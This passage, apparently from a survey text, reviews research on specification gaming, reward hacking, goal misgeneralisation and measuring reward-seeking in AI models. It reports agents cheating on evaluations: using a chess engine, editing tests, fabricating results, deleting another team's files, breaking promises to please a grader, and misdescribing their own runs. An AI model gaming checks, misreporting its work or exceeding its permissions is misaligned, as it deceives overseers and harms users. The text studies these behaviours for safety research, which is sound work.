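To calculate a rate of specification gaming, researchers need a fixed set of runs and a rule for deciding which ones count. The rule can be hard to apply even to a simple task.

Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an earlier test in which OpenAI's model Astra plays one game of chess against a program. According to the prompt, the test would evaluate "your ability to play chess", and only a win would score. Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than any person, was available on the same computer. Astra used it in all 20 runs, winning 19 games and drawing one. None of its final outputs mentioned the engine.

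Hoang then changed the prompt to "your own ability" and linked these words to a short definition that did not mention engines. According to the definition, the test was about what the model could work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Astra read the definition at the start of each of five new runs, never used the engine, and lost every game. To find a shorter prompt that worked, Hoang then tried 41 versions three times each and gave the five most promising ones ten new runs each.

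| What the prompt said | Runs in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|
| "your ability" | 20 of 20 |
| "your own ability", with the full definition | 0 of 5 |
| "your own reasoning", with no definition | 1 of 10 |
| one of three very short definitions that mentioned reasoning | 0 of 30 |
| a short definition that mentioned only knowledge | 3 of 10 |

Hoang argues that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one. A model trained to use tools could plausibly count the tools around it as part of its ability. The results support this argument. Once the instruction was clear, Astra stopped using the engine, even though only a win scored and it had almost no chance of winning without it. A system that pursued the score above all else would have kept using the engine, since no version of the prompt forbade it.

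A reader, Brendan Long, replied that a system that needs such precise wording is itself dangerous. Hoang could try dozens of wordings and see which worked, but someone who gives an agent real work has to know beforehand that it will do what they mean.

Both the instruction and the model seem to be at fault. The instruction didn't say whether Astra could use an engine. But even Hoang concedes that a test of chess ability reasonably implies choosing one's own moves, and most people taking one would ask before consulting an engine. In all 20 runs, Astra acted on the reading that earned the point. These runs count as specification gaming because they measured how well Stockfish plays, not how well Astra does. They are much weaker evidence that Astra deliberately broke a rule. Asking the model before the game whether the instruction allows an engine would help establish that.

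### Comparing two scores

Arguments about intentions are easier to settle in Leike and colleagues' *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which score the intended objective separately. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted these grids for language models. The researchers showed each model the grid as text and told it which moves it could make, but did not describe the goal. Four models each played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. The observed reward is the one the agent receives, and the hidden reward measures what the designers want. Some of the average scores were:

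| Environment | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

An observed reward far above the hidden one suggests gaming but can have other causes. In Absent Supervisor, a short path to the goal crosses a hazardous square. The hidden reward always includes a penalty for crossing it, but the observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. All four models preferred the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. An agent exploiting the supervisor's absence would have taken the longer path when the supervisor was present, so it seems more likely that these models had not inferred the penalty.

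Boat Race is a simple version of the CoastRunners problem, in which the agent earns reward by stepping on arrows around a track. In one episode, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two squares, and continued after this pattern appeared in its written reasoning. The loop looks more like an error than an exploit, which is what Çağatan and Zhao call it, because GPT-5-mini did badly at both the stated objective and the intended one. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, earned more than twice as much observed reward on average. The boat in the CoastRunners lagoon behaved similarly to GPT-5-mini, but it beat human players at the stated objective.

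A mistake can also look like good behaviour. In the Safe Interruptibility test, an agent gets a high hidden reward if it does not resist being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it mistook the square that switches it off for an item to collect, and walked straight onto it.

The prompts did not state the goal, so Çağatan and Zhao tested whether stating it would help. When they told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. The Thinking model scored 48.4 without being told the goal, so they conclude that unclear instructions are not the main problem. The result can also be read differently, because stating the goal closed more than half of the gap between the two models.

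Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller models directly on the observed reward. Training reliably raised the observed reward, but the hidden reward did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding behavior early, and they settled on it before discovering the safer policy. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not fix this. These results are better evidence of a misspecified objective, because the models did get better at what the reward measured.

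### Finding exploits in the record of a run

A gap between two scores does not tell anyone how often agents game their objectives. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, estimates a rate by examining what agents do while they work. The benchmark gives them realistic computing jobs, such as analysing data, searching logs, speeding up a program or reconstructing missing records. The agent can do each job honestly, but may come across a shortcut of the kind that often exists in publicly available tests. Its instructions do not mention cheating or monitoring. A separate program checks whether the result is correct, and fixed rules search the record of the run for six kinds of exploit:

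- using answers or clues that are not part of the task
- altering the code or settings that measure the result
- skipping required steps, or making up their output
- satisfying a weak check with content that does not do the job
- tailoring the work to visible tests
- disrupting the evaluation to avoid a bad score

A run can produce the correct answer and still count as an exploit. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found precomputed answers and copied them instead of searching the log. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero made up plausible accuracy figures for a model it had not trained. Thaman checked the rules for flagging exploits by reading 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones. Three of the flagged runs were doubtful, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit.

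Of the 13 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest, 13.9%. DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 0.6%, although it has the same architecture as R1-Zero and went through the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, so the difference in rates must come from this later training.

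Thaman calls this strong evidence that training dominated by reinforcement learning is associated with more gaming, but not a clean test of reinforcement learning. V3 also learned from examples how an assistant should behave, while R1-Zero did not, which could explain part of the gap. Thaman describes reinforcement learning as one part of the two Claude models' training too, so their scores suggest that it need not lead to much gaming. The gap between V3 and R1-Zero is unlikely to be due to chance, since the sample sizes and confidence intervals imply about 2 exploits by V3 and 38 by R1-Zero, out of roughly 275 evaluations each.

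The cheating rate also depends on how hard the task is. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, decoys and tighter limits, but kept the same shortcuts. Honest solutions took a median of 23 steps instead of 12, and all 13 models cheated more. R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's to 1.8% and Claude Opus 4.5's to 1.2%. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to mean much separately, but a rise in all 13 models is unlikely to be due to chance.

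Removing shortcuts, through stricter checks and less access to files that the task did not require, lowered the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and hardly changed the success rate. Thaman concludes that agents exploit a task when the exploit is simpler than the honest solution. The models' written reasoning fits this account. Where Thaman could read it, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit justification, and many models described the shortcut as a sensible way to save effort.

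### Counting attempts

Some testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, count attempts to cheat whether or not they succeed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope or explicitly forbidden in order to reach the goal by a shortcut. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of letters and numbers by hacking a simulated computer system within stated limits.

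AISI had another language model read the full record of each run and label any cheating. The institute revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that people had identified. It treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some attempts.

All five models tried to cheat in some of their runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With this many runs, chance could easily explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, but probably not the one between the highest and lowest rates. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and thinks a model's training matters more.

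When AISI asked the models about their own runs, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and called it wrong less than half the time. They often described a forbidden action as allowed, which AISI thinks could sometimes be a misunderstanding. The models METR tested had disavowed cheating when asked about it. A model's general views on cheating may therefore be a poor guide to how it describes its own conduct.

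Agents that game a test are not always looking for its answers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked, not stealing answer keys.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) counts agents' attempts to find existing fixes when none of those attempts could succeed. Eight models worked on 20 hard problems from three large open-source software projects, with three runs per problem, and Claude Opus 4.8 served as a baseline. Programmers had already fixed these problems in later versions of the software, but Gui made sure the agents could not reach any copy of the fixes.

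Gui sorts the attempts into three levels of severity by how far the agent went beyond where an engineer would normally work. Nearly every model made such attempts, mainly on the hardest problems. Only one of the baseline's actions matched Gui's list, and it was probably ordinary engineering on that problem. Gui reports which kinds of attempt each model made on each problem, but does not give an overall rate or rank the models.

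According to Gui, the models learned this habit in training environments where the answer was available. That would explain why they search for an answer that is not there, but the experiment cannot confirm this because it did not compare different kinds of training.

The definition is also debatable. Gui counts it as reward hacking if a model searches the computer for the published fix, but as honest work if the model remembers the same fix from its training data. In an ordinary software job, checking whether somebody has already fixed a bug is good practice. It is a problem here because the test is supposed to measure whether the model can work out the fix by itself, which is the same difficulty as with Astra and the chess engine.

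### From 0.8% to 62.8%

The widest range of rates comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety and security of AI models. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed results for 20 models on a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and gives these results:

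| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order of neighbouring models in the table means little because the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance. Developers also seem able to reduce the problem, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. It is unclear from the rates alone whether the newer models understand better what users want or have mainly learned to avoid the kinds of cheating that testers look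 for. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Besides fooling a scorer, Gray Swan's definition includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, somebody asked an agent to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. The agent deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Like the robot that breaks a vase while carrying boxes, it damaged something not mentioned in the request.

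### Why the rates cannot be compared

GPT-5.4 in AISI's test and Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's both had a rate of 14.1%. The tests count different things in different situations, so the matching rates do not mean that the two models cheat equally often.

| Test | What counts | What the agent could exploit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | six kinds of exploit, even if the answer is right | shortcuts typical of public tests | 0% to 13.9% |
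| Çağatan and Zhao | no single act; they compare two scores | a flaw built into the reward | score gaps, no rate |
| AISI | attempts to go out of scope or break explicit rules | weaknesses in cybersecurity tests | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Gui | attempts to find an existing fix | nothing that could succeed | no overall rate |
| Gray Swan | cheating, crossing boundaries and some side effects | openings in 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8% |

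AISI's definition would probably not cover the boat in the lagoon, the standard example of specification gaming, because the boat broke no rule and stayed within its game. Gray Swan would count the deleted files, but they do not clearly fit any of Thaman's six kinds of exploit.

Even under one definition of specification gaming, the measured rate depends on which loopholes a test contains. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text-based games so that a program could detect when an agent used them. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden file containing the solution, but exploited a bug in the game's code in 28% of its trials. Grok 4.1 Fast used the hidden solution in 56.3% of trials and the bug in 32%, while Qwen3.6-Plus used the solution in 12% and the bug in 50%. Grok would therefore look worse than Qwen on a test with many hidden solutions and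 few bugs, and better on a test with the opposite mix.

The reported rate of cheating also depends on the denominator. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 tasks. The models passed 41.5% of all runs, but only 26.1% of all runs were passed without cheating. Passes by cheating therefore made up 15.4% of all runs and 37.1% of successful runs. The paper reports that earlier audits of cybersecurity tests found cheating in 0.3% of all logs in one case and 3.4% of successful runs in another.

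Instructions also affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis found that the strictest warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four models cheated more after a warning. Astra used the chess engine every time in Hoang's original test, while GPT-6.2 Astra, apparently a later version, has the lowest rate on Gray Swan's list.

Agents also respond to what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When this record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Some of the agents with an empty record may have thought that passing the tests was all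 anyone wanted, because their instructions came close to making the tests the whole objective.

The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. On that problem, 70% of the agents with this experience cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. Each agent in Thaman's benchmark works alone, so a low rate of cheating there is weak evidence about how the same model will behave in a team.

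## A correct objective and a wrong learned goal

A system that games its objective gets a high score for a bad result, but training can also produce a system that does badly on a correct objective. Suppose the cleaning company fixes its reward so that the robot earns points only for dirt that is gone from the floor at the end of a run. In all the training homes, nearly all the dirt is just inside the front door. The robot may learn to look for dirt or to drive to the front door and vacuum there, and either policy earns close to full points. In a home where people take their shoes off outside and spill flour in the kitchen, a robot that learned to drive to the door will still steer around the furniture well, but it will vacuum a clean patch of floor by the door and leave the flour in the kitchen.

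Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. A learned goal is what a trained system actually pursues, and in the new home the robot keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue the wrong one. Goal misgeneralisation differs from misspecification in how well the robot scores on its stated objective. The robot on the doormat scores badly, whereas the robot that tips out its bin, a case of misspecification, scores well.

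Misgeneralisation also differs from incompetence. A robot that gets stuck under an unfamiliar sofa has failed to generalise, but it isn't pursuing anything. *Goal Misgeneralization* therefore counts only cases where the system could achieve the intended goal in the new situation, perhaps after a little extra training, but its behaviour fits some other goal. "Goal" here describes behaviour, so the system need not represent the goal internally or want anything.

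### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents learning a wrong goal from a correct objective. Their best-known one uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

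In training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward, so the reward could not determine which one the agent learned. Going right is presumably easier to learn because it doesn't require recognising a coin.

The agent might also have learned to run to the wall behind the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. Yet the part of the network that predicts future reward predicted the most reward just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The network had thus learned two different substitutes for the coin, one in the part that chooses actions and one in the part that predicts reward.

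An agent can also learn to treat a useful intermediate step as the goal. In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers changed the levels to have twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless.

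Langosco and colleagues propose a test of whether such agents have goals. It compares how likely a path is to come from an agent heading for a particular place or from one merely reacting to what is in front of it. They tried the test on artificial paths in a grid. The probability that the agent was heading for a particular place was 99.99% for paths leading efficiently to where the goal used to be, and about 7% for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun the evidence of a goal is the agent's behaviour.

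More varied training can prevent the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. When *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the experiment, placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them everywhere. But in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), reports a method whose agent learned to seek the coin after training only on levels with the coin at the right. The agent kept learning in the new levels, but without any information about reward there.

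These fixes are easier when someone knows which feature to vary. Designers of a household robot would have to notice that the dirt in their training homes is always near the door, and every other regularity of that kind.

The regularity can even be the length of the training episodes. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a grid in which an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. Shields earn no points, so the best policy is to collect them while monsters remain and then collect apples. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like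 one trained on 200-step episodes.

The 25-step agent did not ignore apples completely. Its behaviour fell between the intended goal and "always prefer shields", so a learned goal can be partly wrong.

A model can also learn the wrong goal without reinforcement learning. In another of the paper's examples, a language model saw ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown quantities before working out a sum. When it was then asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" Every sample had included a question, so the samples were as consistent with always asking a question as with asking only when necessary.

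The paper acknowledges that researchers designed most of these cases to produce misgeneralisation. The cases show that a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct objective, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

### Outer and inner alignment

Many researchers describe the two kinds of failure as problems of outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the stated objective matches the intended one, and inner alignment means that the learned goal matches the stated objective. An outer failure is therefore a gap between the ideal and design specifications, and an inner failure is a gap between the design and revealed specifications. In these terms, the boat in the CoastRunners lagoon is an outer failure and the agent that runs past the coin is an inner one.

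The inner problem goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that covers a narrower case. *Goal Misgeneralization* explains that this case is "mesa-optimisation", in which training produces a model that searches for good actions according to an objective represented inside it. Training is then the outer optimiser and the model is the inner one, and their objectives may differ. Langosco and colleagues stress that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. An agent can run to the right without searching through plans or representing any objective.

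The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Designers can correct a reward that favours bad behaviour, and they can add new situations to training if the reward was right but the system generalised badly. But in more complicated cases, it isn't clear which problem has occurred.

Rohin Shah, who worked on the apple-and-shield experiment, makes this objection in *Pop quiz*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. He imagines an AI system that writes changes to software and earns a reward whenever programmers accept one. In training, the programmers always judge correctly whether a change is useful. Once in use, the system forces people to spend all day accepting worthless changes. Shah put this to more than ten full-time alignment researchers, and most called it an outer failure. He then added that the system had noticed it was in training and had written useful changes only to gain trust.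 Almost everyone called this an inner failure. But the added detail is compatible with the original story, so both versions can describe the same event, and it cannot clearly belong to a different category in each.

It is hard to say what the stated objective was. If it was "write changes that a programmer would judge useful", it was correct and the system learned the wrong goal. If it was "get a programmer to click accept", it was wrong from the start. Both objectives give the same rewards for everything that happened in training and differ only in situations that never arose, so the difference between them cannot have influenced the system.

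*Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests classifying failures by their main cause instead, either incorrect rewards in training or the way the system tends to generalise. Shah replies that many failures have no single main cause. The agent that hoarded shields is a fair example. Its rewards were correct, but the designers chose to stop each episode after 25 steps, which Kenton and colleagues would count as part of the design specification. Shah recommends asking directly about the quality of the feedback and the range of situations in training, which is more informative than arguing over the label.

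Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objects to the division as a research strategy. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes the strategy he rejects as capturing what people want in a loss function, training an AI with it, and getting the AI to care only about optimising that function. Turner thinks each step involves an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. He had already argued against the assumption that training a system with a reward tends to make it pursue reward.

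### What reward does in training

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Reward affects a policy through training, which adjusts the network to make rewarded actions more likely.
2. The adjustment builds on whatever computation led to the action. If a robot recognised a piece of rubbish and dropped it in a bin, training strengthens the recognition and the movements that followed.
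3. Early in training, that computation is unlikely to be about reward. A robot learning to handle rubbish has no more reason to represent its reward than to represent the colour of the wall behind the bin.
4. By the time a system understands where its reward comes from, it already has other goals. A robot that wants rubbish in bins can foresee that pressing its own reward button would train it to press buttons instead, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

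Turner concludes that reward shapes a policy but need not become its goal. He calls a system a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one, and he does not expect training to produce such a system by default.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that want high reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If the goal in a game is the only red object, training favours agents that go to red objects as much as agents that want points. He also points to evolution, which selected for passing on genes without producing people who care mainly about that. CoinRun supports his argument, since its agent learned to want neither points nor the coin.

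An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* is better evidence, because its agent could observe its own reward. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could observe each penalty, so it would have stopped following if it had been pursuing reward.

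Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner thinks these theorems hardly apply to real systems, because they assume far more exploration than is possible. For example, a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. But his argument covers only methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning in a model of the environment. A program that looks ahead and picks the move with the highest score, as Samuel's did, is built to pursue a high score. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and argues that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

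Turner's argument also resolves less of the misspecification problem than he suggests when he advises people to stop worrying about finding objectives that are safe to maximise. A faulty reward strengthens faulty behaviour whether or not the system cares about reward. The boat in the lagoon, for example, had no concept of points but still went round in circles. The argument does weaken the inference from theorems about perfect maximisers, such as those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, to predictions about trained systems.

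The third premise is the doubtful one for language models. A robot may start training with no notion of reward, but a language model has already read about rewards, unit tests and graders. If it considers what a grader will check and then earns a high score, training can strengthen that line of thought. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case, and he has since accepted that it makes the pursuit of reward more likely than he had thought.

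### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Some models reason about graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked an unfinished version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

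The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, picked that transcript for its clarity. Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether a model is seeking reward, because a model can act on what it expects a grader to reward without writing this down. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour changes with what it believes the grader rewards.

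Reward-seeking is broader than Turner's reward optimiser because it includes a model that satisfies graders only as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training. It also differs from specification gaming. A model may skip difficult tests out of narrow habit, without considering the grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. Reward-seeking is therefore hard to detect, because when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader does the same thing as one that follows the developers.

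To separate them, the researchers had to make a model believe that the grader and another party wanted different things. Saying so in the prompt does not work well, because models suspect a test. The researchers used fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished or partly trained model, in four steps:

1. They described two fictional worlds. In one, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
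2. A language model wrote thousands of documents set in each world, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents stated what each party preferred but never showed an AI model acting on it.
3. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on the documents from each world.
4. Both copies did the same programming tasks, and the researchers counted how often each used a list comprehension.

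The difference between the copies is the grader gap:

grader gap = R(grader wants f, user wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, user wants f)

where f is a feature of the code, here list comprehensions, and R is the share of programs that have it. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means that the model sides with the user.

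The documents need to include the opposing preference. In early trials they gave only one party's view, and models inferred that the other parties agreed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured comprehensions and inferred that the leadership would want to comply.

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, copies saved at different points during training. All came from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Besides comprehensions, the researchers tested the choice of quotation marks and the handling of errors. They tested every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint.

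Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's lead over each of its three rivals tended to grow during training. The gaps between parties other than the grader stayed flat or changed comparatively little. They should have grown too if later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better. The rise in the grader's lead was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but results were mixed on two of the other sets that the researchers examined closely.

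Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In the promise task, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but the task turns out to be impossible without that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other set these preferences were swapped. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

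| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The last column gives the difference between the two values of ln(R / (1 − R)). The researchers prefer this measure for averages because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On either measure, the late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. A second task, which gives the model a reason to falsify reports to a regulator, produced a similar result.

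The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, so those documents did not make it dishonest. It became honest when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also said that the leadership wanted the task finished.

### How far to trust the measurement

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, it found that the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers blame that copy's training, which had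 worked less well than the others'. This is plausible, since the original model already favoured the grader, but it leaves some doubt about the method's results when the differences it measures are small.

A more independent check used models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks that it could pass by editing the tests, and the model learned to do so. On list comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the one that gamed tests. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the model seems to have learned something more general than that behaviour. The gap for a second model, Kimi K2.5, rose only from 2 points to 15 after similar training. Redwood's independent impression was that this model had learned gaming less strongly.

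The o3 results do not show that released models break promises to please graders, because the four checkpoints came from a single run and had no safety training. Safety training might remove the tendency, or it might only teach a model that graders reward honesty, so that the model looks honest wherever it expects a grader. The study cannot show which of these happened in any released model.

The 33-point gap for gpt-oss-120b comes from a model that OpenAI had released, but it concerns a harmless matter of style. The size of a single gap is also less reliable than a change in the gap, because the documents about one party may be more convincing than those about another. The same documents were used before and after Redwood's training, so a difference in how convincing they are cannot explain the rise to 86.

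Most of the tasks were short, and the researchers had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked. Finding no gap in a new model could mean that the model does not seek reward or that the fine-tuning failed. A more capable model might also notice that somebody had altered its beliefs.

Evidence from other developers is less direct. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Awareness alone is not reward-seeking, but in Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also intervened on the model's internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

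### Bad and good behaviour that spreads

If training on flawed tests teaches a model to follow its grader in general, the model may also misbehave outside those tests. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, rewarding models for gaming tests made them misbehave in situations unlike those in training. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody rewarded the wider misbehaviour. Across several such studies, it has included harmful advice, deception and sabotage of safety research.

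One remedy, known as inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that gaming is acceptable. For example, the instructions for a coding task might include a statement that only passing the tests matters. A model that edits the tests is then doing what the instructions allow, so the reward no longer teaches it to act against its developers' wishes. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere. The technique also leaves the tests unrepaired, and a model that has practised editing them may continue to do so.

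Good behaviour can spread too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI study, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations in twelve fields, including health, law and engineering. For each conversation, they used a list of criteria to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The comparison model received the same amount of training, but only on the ordinary data.

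The model with the new data did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and helpfulness, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

The researchers then limited the new conversations to health. The resulting model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, including tests of deception and of gaming in code. On impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding gaming rose from 0.136 to 0.400, which is a large gain, although the model evidently still gamed many of the tasks.

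A further experiment separated the effect of the reward from that of the conversations. Seven of ten representative evaluations improved significantly with the original reward criteria, but none did when the researchers kept the same mix of conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead. The content of the reward therefore mattered, which fits Turner's advice to think of reward as a way of building good habits.

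The improvement was also harder to undo. When the models were told to act as a bad medical adviser, the comparison model's average score on health and mental health fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model trained with the beneficial data fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. After training on bad medical advice, that model also kept more of its good behaviour outside medicine. But the comparison model in this second test had had no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning may account for some of the difference.

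Jagadeesh and colleagues interpret their results as a change in the model's general tendencies. But the same scores could come from a model that values honesty or from one that has learned that graders value it. The spread from health to coding also fits both explanations, because many graders reward honest and careful answers. Fine-tuning two copies on opposite beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, would help distinguish the two explanations.

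## Bringing rules back into training

Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded a model for truthfulness and openness to correction, scoring its conduct regardless of the results of its advice. Developers can also add rules of conduct to outcome-based training by limiting how often a system does something forbidden, scoring each step of its work, or training it on a written standard. But somebody still has to choose the limit, judge the steps or write the standard, and can make new mistakes.

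### Limits on forbidden behaviour

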